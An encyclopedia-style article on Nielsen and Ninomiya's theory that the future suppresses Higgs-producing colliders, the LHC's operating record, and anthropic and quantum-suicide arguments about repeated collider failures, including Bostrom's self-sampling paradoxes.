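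Making the stop cards rare does not help, because the expected excess is always smaller than their share of the deck. A card that stops the LHC for one week prevents few Higgs particles, so the theory predicts that it will be drawn only slightly more often than chance. The single draw avoids this difficulty only because its card can close the LHC permanently.

### Whether CERN would obey the card

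If CERN would run the LHC whichever card was drawn, both results would lead to the same number of Higgs particles, and the theory would predict a fair draw. In *A2_6 Do not shut down the LHC!* (2009), Evill, Johnson and colleagues played the card game at the University of Leicester with a random number generator and found that the results followed elementary probability theory. Their draw did not bind CERN, so the result does not test the theory. There is no sign that CERN ever held a binding draw.

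William Eckhardt treats the draw as a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it expects a person to leave a second, smaller prize alone. The predictor has already acted by the time the person chooses, so the person seems to lose nothing by taking both prizes. Yet people who would take both usually find the box empty. Similarly, once the close card has been drawn, running the LHC cannot change it. But if the theory is true, only an organisation that would obey the close card has an unusually high chance of drawing it. A free card would suggest that the theory was false and that the draw had not been a Newcomb problem.

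Silagadze objects that nothing in the imaginary action makes closure by a card more probable than destruction by terrorists, since either would prevent the LHC from producing Higgs particles. Nielsen and Ninomiya assume only that the card and an ordinary failure keep their normal relative probabilities, so they do not need the harmless outcome to be favoured. But Silagadze adds that destroying the LHC would better guarantee that it never runs, which does threaten their assumption. A later director general could reverse a closure. If the chance of that were nine in ten, the card would have only about a tenth of the weight under the theory that Nielsen and Ninomiya assign to it.

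### The LHC's record from 2008

The LHC circulated its first beams on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, an electrical connection between two magnets failed, helium escaped explosively, and repairs took more than a year. Nielsen told University Post that this accident and the closure of the American collider were "not normal". But a bad connection is an ordinary fault in a new machine. A delay is also weak evidence for the theory unless it reduces the number of Higgs particles the machine eventually makes.

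The LHC restarted in November 2009 and ran at 3.5 TeV per beam from 2010. Early in 2012, according to *String Theory Skeptics and Multiverse Mania*, its operators planned to raise this to 4 TeV and collect three to four times as much data as in 2011. On 4 July, CERN announced that the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, had found a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV, which further measurements identified as a Higgs particle. Based on the amount of data and the standard production rate, about 400,000 Higgs particles had been made in the two detectors by the time of the announcement, more than the 300,000 that Nielsen had set as the approximate limit for his theory.

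The beams reached 6.5 TeV in 2015 and 6.8 TeV in 2022, close to the design energy of 7 TeV. The same calculation gives more than 50 million Higgs particles in the two detectors by the end of 2025. Nielsen's estimate implies that every 300,000 Higgs particles reduce a history's weight by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Fifty million would reduce it by a factor of about 10^72, so almost any ordinary failure would have been more likely than successful running.

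| Where the effect might set in | Authors' figure | LHC's record |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs particles, Nielsen's estimate of 2010 | 300,000 | More than 50 million |
| Higgs particles, compared with events on Earth over a few years | 10^3, or 10^6 when corrected | Far exceeded |
| Higgs particles, compared with the Earth's whole history | 10^7.5, or 10^10.5 when corrected | Lower figure passed, higher one not reached |
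| Rate of collisions | Below the SSC's planned rate | About 20 times the SSC's planned rate |
| Beam energy | Between 1 and 20 TeV | 6.8 TeV |

A threshold of 10^10.5 Higgs particles would be consistent with these results, but it would also remove the theory's only evidence. The SSC would have made more Higgs particles per collision than the LHC, but its planned collision rate was much lower. By a rough extrapolation, the SSC would have made about 3 million a year in each detector, so the LHC has already made about as many as the SSC would have made in ten years. If that number is below the threshold, the theory does not explain why Congress cancelled the SSC.

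A threshold in beam energy is harder to exclude. Nielsen and Ninomiya assumed that its probability was spread evenly over the logarithm of energy, which puts about 36 per cent of it between the LHC's 6.8 TeV and the SSC's 20 TeV. The LHC's record also doesn't test the baryon alternative, because that depends on collisions energetic enough to destroy protons or neutrons. A larger machine could test both possibilities. Quanta Magazine's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026) describes a proposed Future Circular Collider that would collide protons at about seven times the LHC's energy by the end of the century. Each beam would be well above the SSC's 20 TeV, but nobody yet knows whether the collider will be built.

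Nielsen and Ninomiya's prediction that Higgs particles would decay early, and so appear over a broader range of energies, has also failed so far. The signal is as narrow as the detectors can resolve, about 1 to 2 GeV, and the measured production rate agrees with the standard theory to within roughly 6 per cent.

### The theory after the discovery

Nielsen was still interested in the subject after the discovery. University Post's *Famous Copenhagen physicist retires* says he became an emeritus professor in September 2011 and remained heavily engaged in research. He counted the LHC's success in favour of his revised theory of 2015, but he revised it after seeing the result, and the original theory had predicted the opposite.

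Nielsen has continued to develop the mathematics of complex actions with the physicist Keiichi Nagao. With a complex action, some parts of a quantum state grow over time relative to others. Nagao and Nielsen argue that after a long time only the fastest-growing parts matter. These all grow at the same rate, so dividing by the total probability removes the growth and leaves something very close to ordinary quantum mechanics. They have also studied versions in which a state at the end of time helps determine what happens now. In these versions, the formula for the average result of a measurement can give a complex number, which no instrument could show. They found that the average becomes real if one chooses the initial and final states that make the transition between them as probable as possible. To the extent that this work reconciles a complex action with ordinary experiments, it also weakens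 the reason to expect bad luck at a collider.

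## Anthropic and quantum-suicide explanations of a collider that keeps failing

Unlike Nielsen and Ninomiya's explanation, another possible explanation for repeated failures at the LHC requires no influence from the future. If a working collider destroyed the world, nobody would be left to see it work, so anyone still alive would have seen only failures. This would be an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only surviving or existing observers can collect it. Philosophers call reasoning that allows for such effects anthropic.

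### Quantum suicide on a global scale

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. A machine is built to kill its user instantly and painlessly at the press of a button. It works in most branches, but in a few the button jams or the power fails, and the user survives only in those. To the survivors, the machine always seems to malfunction. If the machine is instead set to fire only when a lottery ticket loses, most survivors will hold winning tickets, provided that the machine breaks down much less often than tickets win.

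A collider could have the same effect on everyone at once. Physicists have considered the possibility that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. If so, a violent enough collision might start vacuum decay, a transition to a lower state that would destroy the Earth without warning. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in *Mind Children* (1988) that if something stopped an accelerator every time anyone tried to start it, this might be a sign that the machine was deadly. The Uehiro Centre's *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth*, a 2009 post on Oxford's practical ethics blog, compares Moravec's suggestion with Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory.

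### How many failures would be enough

On 20 September 2008, the day after the LHC's accident, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* how often the machine would have to fail before people should consider an anthropic explanation. He offered 10, 20 and 50 as possible answers. He adapted the question from an exercise he had learned from the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, about how many heads in a row would convince someone that a coin was fixed. A person who needs a long run of heads must have thought a fixed coin very improbable to begin with.

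A commenter, Z. M. Davis, worked out one answer, assuming odds of a billion to one against the LHC being deadly and a 1/5 chance of an ordinary failure on each attempt to start it. If the LHC is deadly, everyone who survives an attempt has seen a failure, so Davis multiplied the odds that it is deadly by five for each failure. Twelve failures multiply the odds by about 244 million and thirteen by about 1.2 billion, so after the thirteenth the LHC is slightly more likely than not to be deadly.

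The Uehiro Centre post gives a figure of 30 failures in a row, all for unrelated reasons. It puts the chance that anything beyond faulty hardware was at work at 2 in a billion. From there, about 30 failures would be needed if each attempt had an even chance of an ordinary failure. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg probably wrote the post. He had reported the same result in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, adding that it allowed for some chance of foul play.

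Yudkowsky could not give a consistent answer himself. In a follow-up, *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, he imagined that each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of failing naturally, and thought that after 20 failures in a row he would want to bet on another. Twenty failures multiply the odds by about a million, so his willingness to bet implied a starting probability of around one in a million. But he also thought that figure was too high, because he would much rather run the LHC than press a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world.

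These calculations also leave out more ordinary explanations. Other commenters on Yudkowsky's first post pointed out that a design flaw or a group of saboteurs could make every attempt fail. If such a flaw has a starting probability of one in a thousand, each failure multiplies its odds by five as well, so it stays about a million times more probable than a deadly collider, however often the machine fails. The failures would favour the deadly collider only if they had plainly unrelated causes and continued after engineers had looked hard for flaws and sabotage.

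### Whether a failure is evidence at all

A commenter who used the name simon argued that failures should not change the probability of a deadly LHC at all. Bayes' theorem gives

P(deadly | failure) = P(deadly) × P(failure | deadly) / P(failure).

A magnet is no more likely to break in a collider that could destroy the world than in a harmless one. P(failure | deadly) therefore equals P(failure), and the two cancel in Bayes' theorem, so a failure doesn't change the probability that the collider is deadly. Knowing that one has survived the failure doesn't change it either, because a collider that fails to start cannot destroy anyone.

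In effect, simon measured failures as a share of all branches, while Davis measured them as a share of the branches with survivors. Imagine 1,000 branches in which physicists try to start the LHC, with the same 1/5 chance of an ordinary failure. The LHC fails in 200 of them whether it is harmless or deadly, which is simon's point. It runs in the other 800, and destroys them if it is deadly. The 200 branches with a failure therefore contain all the survivors if the LHC is deadly, but only a fifth of them if it is harmless. Davis's factor of five comes from this difference.

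The choice between them depends on how people should reason from the fact that they are observers. Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) defines the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class. If that class consists of everyone alive after the attempt, self-sampling yields Davis's factor of five. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. A harmless LHC leaves five times as many survivors, so the hypothesis that it is harmless starts with five times the weight. Seeing a failure then favours a deadly LHC by a factor of five, and the two effects cancel. Someone who accepts both assumptions therefore agrees with simon.

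Allan Crossman, another commenter, gave an example that makes self-sampling look natural. God creates ten people in red rooms and then flips a coin to decide whether to create ten million more in blue rooms. Crossman thought anyone waking in a red room should conclude that the blue rooms were almost certainly empty. Self-sampling gives odds of about a million to one for that conclusion, but adding self-indication brings the odds back to even.

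Both rules have awkward consequences. With self-indication, a philosopher could become confident that the universe is enormous simply because she exists. Bostrom explains that self-sampling supports the Doomsday argument, which infers from the relatively small number of people born so far that humanity will probably die out sooner than other evidence suggests. But he also argues that cosmologists need something like self-sampling. In a large enough universe somebody makes every possible observation, so a theory can be tested only by asking what a typical observer would see. Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he was using self-sampling without self-indication, and added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take." The economist Robin Hanson at first treated the failures as possible evidence, but later agreed with simon and accepted self-indication.

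Even without self-indication, Davis's result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the other branches are real. If there is only one world, a failure has a 1/5 chance whether or not the LHC is deadly, so under self-sampling it doesn't change the probability that the LHC is deadly. The second is that the reference class excludes observers from before the first attempt. If it includes them, and a surviving world would have as many observers afterwards as before, thirteen failures multiply the odds that the LHC is deadly by slightly less than 2, instead of by 1.2 billion.

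Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) reaches a conclusion like simon's about catastrophes in general, without relying on self-indication. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and, unlike an Earthling, could have discovered that a disaster had wiped out life there. He argues that if both know the same history, they should draw the same conclusion about the risk. Applied to the LHC, a Martian who saw it fail would have no reason to think it deadly, since a harmless machine would have failed just as often, and people on Earth have no extra evidence that would justify a different answer. This is a strong argument against treating failures as a warning, because it gives survivors no special position while keeping all the facts they know.

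### A card draw before a deadly collider

Suppose physicists draw a card before starting a deadly collider. The close card has probability p = 10^-6, the rough figure in Nielsen and Ninomiya's 2009 paper, and an ordinary failure has probability a = 1/100. Out of a billion branches, about 1,000 get the close card and 10 million get a free card followed by an accident. In the other 990 million, the collider works and nobody survives. Among the branches with survivors, the ratio of close cards to accidents is therefore p to a. Nielsen and Ninomiya assume the same ratio for a world in which their theory is true and something stops the LHC. In their theory's terms, a deadly collider is like an extreme case in which every history with a working machine has zero weight.

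But the same draw supports the two theories differently. Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory changes the probability that the machine will fail, so simon's argument does not apply to it. The imaginary action would be similar to an exception simon allowed, a physical law that made a dangerous collider more likely to break down. If the imaginary action is certain to stop the LHC, drawing the close card multiplies the odds on their theory by 1/(a+p), or about 100 in this example. For a deadly collider, self-sampling among survivors in many worlds gives the same factor, but adding self-indication reduces it to 1. Self-sampling counts only the surviving branches, much as Nielsen and Ninomiya's formula gives nearly all the probability to histories in which the LHC does not run.

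The theories also differ on whether disasters happen in parallel worlds. If the collider is deadly and there are many worlds, people in the other branches exist and die. Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory, as the Uehiro Centre post notes, involves no such disasters. Histories with many Higgs particles tend not to happen.

The two explanations also differ in timing. A deadly collider cannot produce a selection effect until it would have started making dangerous collisions, because until then there are observers in every branch. Yudkowsky therefore thought it premature to explain the September 2008 accident this way. Crossman suggested that old failures would become evidence once the first collisions were overdue. On that view, people would raise their estimate of the danger on a predictable date without learning anything new about the machine, which is another reason to distrust the reasoning.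 Nielsen and Ninomiya's effect could appear at any time, so the SSC's cancellation could count as evidence immediately.

The selection effect also requires the destruction to be quick. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that, on some assumptions, a black hole might take 27 years to consume the Earth. In that case, many people would see the collider working before the Earth was destroyed.

If running the LHC caused immediate and certain destruction, nobody would survive to see a successful run. The LHC's years of operation have therefore refuted that idea for the energies it has reached. By contrast, a successful run only weakens Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory, because they never thought the LHC was certain to be stopped. A small chance that each run destroys the world is harder to rule out. By simon's and Thomas's reasoning, every safe run is evidence against such a danger, but someone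 who thinks survivors should never be surprised to have survived could learn nothing about it from any number of safe runs.

In their 2009 paper, Nielsen and Ninomiya mention that Nielsen and his collaborators had earlier proposed backward causation in connection with a "vacuum bomb", in which humanity would cause a new vacuum to appear. The danger resembles the vacuum decay in the quantum-suicide story, but the proposed influence on earlier events does not depend on who survives to observe them.

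### Wiring the collider to bad news

If either explanation were right, people might try to put the collider to use. Yudkowsky asked whether, after 100 failures in a row, anyone would support keeping the LHC ready and firing it only after an event such as nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash. The Uehiro Centre post extends this idea to an LHC connected to an internet feed, which would start the collider whenever the stock market fell, terrorists attacked or someone became ill, so that the only surviving observers would see good news.

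The device would have to be reliable. Let b be the probability of the bad event and a the probability that the collider fails to fire. Survivors then see the bad event with a probability of

ab / (1 - b + ab).

If b = 1/10 and a = 1/100, this is about 1 in 900. But if the collider fires unless a one-in-a-million event occurs, and the failure rate is the same, survivors would see that event only about once in 10,000 times and a broken collider the rest of the time. For the method to work, the machine must fail much less often than the desired outcome occurs. A machine that has just failed 100 times in a row is therefore a poor candidate. One commenter, prase, said he would expect it to fail again.

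Commenters on *Hamster in Tutu Shuts Down Large Hadron Collider*, a later LessWrong post, discussed using the LHC to decide close elections. One warned that this would not work as people intended. If the contest were even and the collider failed one time in five, the unwanted party would still win in one of every six surviving branches, and the LHC would then break down in those branches.

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, objected that the device would not help anyone even if it worked. In his example, a terrorist attack occurs in one of ten branches, and CERN has promised to fire the LHC a week after any attack. Firing it kills everyone in that branch. The people in the other nine are no better off, because they were never going to suffer an attack. The device raises the proportion of survivors who live in peaceful branches but does not create any more peaceful branches.

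This objection does not apply to Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory, in which the threat to run the LHC would make the attack less likely. With b = 1/10, a = 1/100 and an effect strong enough to rule out a working collider, the chance of an attack would really fall to about 1 in 900, and nobody would have to die. But the same mechanism could also stop the LHC through other disasters, so the failure probability in the formula would have to include them all.

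Hanson rejected the device on moral grounds. He wrote that he would not want to kill most versions of himself, even if he were confident that some version would always survive somewhere. The Uehiro Centre post replies that if it were wrong to make one's own world a smaller share of all worlds, it would also be wrong to play a hand of poker, which divides the future into many improbable outcomes. This comparison does not answer Hanson's objection to killing people, because the poker players are still alive in all of those outcomes.

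In the discussion of *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, Yudkowsky faced a related objection that if survival is no evidence about whether the LHC is deadly, Bayes' theorem implies that a deadly LHC doesn't threaten people's survival, so they shouldn't care about the danger. Yudkowsky replied that what people expect to experience and what they value are separate questions. If a computer copies someone and gives both copies a cookie, the person can be as certain of getting a cookie as they would be without the copying, but twice as many cookies are eaten. This reply can explain why someone who expected to survive would still care about the people who died, but it gives no reason to treat a failure as evidence that the LHC is deadly.

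### Plans that seem to prevent disasters

Bostrom shows that self-sampling can produce similar effects without killing anyone. In one of his examples, Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and having a child would lead to billions of descendants. Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and Eve then resolves to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. If any other card is on top, she and Adam would be the first two of billions of people, which self-sampling makes extremely improbable. They should therefore expect to find the queen, as though Eve's decision had changed the earlier shuffle.

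UN++ is a version that people might one day carry out. A powerful world government learns that bursts of gamma rays from space may soon damage human settlements but would not wipe out humanity. It commits to creating a vast number of additional people if a burst occurs. Suppose a burst has a 90 per cent chance of occurring, and the plan would multiply the total number of people who ever live by 1,000. Someone living before the possible burst would have a far more unusual place in history if it happened than if it did not. Self-sampling reduces the chance of a burst to about 0.9 per cent. Adding self-indication brings it back to 90 per cent, because the history with a burst contains 1,000 times as many people.

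Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, answers the Adam and Eve cases by distinguishing a cause from an indication. A falling barometer is a sign of rain but does not cause it. Likewise, Adam's intention gives him reason to expect a coincidence but no power to produce one. An outside observer who knew the same facts about the world would expect only the ordinary odds. People alive today can also say the trick would almost certainly have failed, because they know billions of people came after Adam. Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory also differs from these cases because even an outside observer who accepted it would expect the close card to come up more often than chance.

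UN++ is harder to dismiss because nobody yet knows how many people will come after the present generation. Self-sampling makes a government less likely to adopt such a plan, since adopting it would probably lead to an enormous population. If the plan would otherwise have an even chance of adoption, self-sampling reduces that chance to about 9 per cent on the figures above. But a government that had already adopted it would still have reason to expect no burst. Bostrom argues that most of the paradoxes are only apparent, but he finds the remaining ones serious enough to abandon self-sampling over all observers. He replaces it with a theory in which the reference class can be narrower and can vary with the observer's situation.
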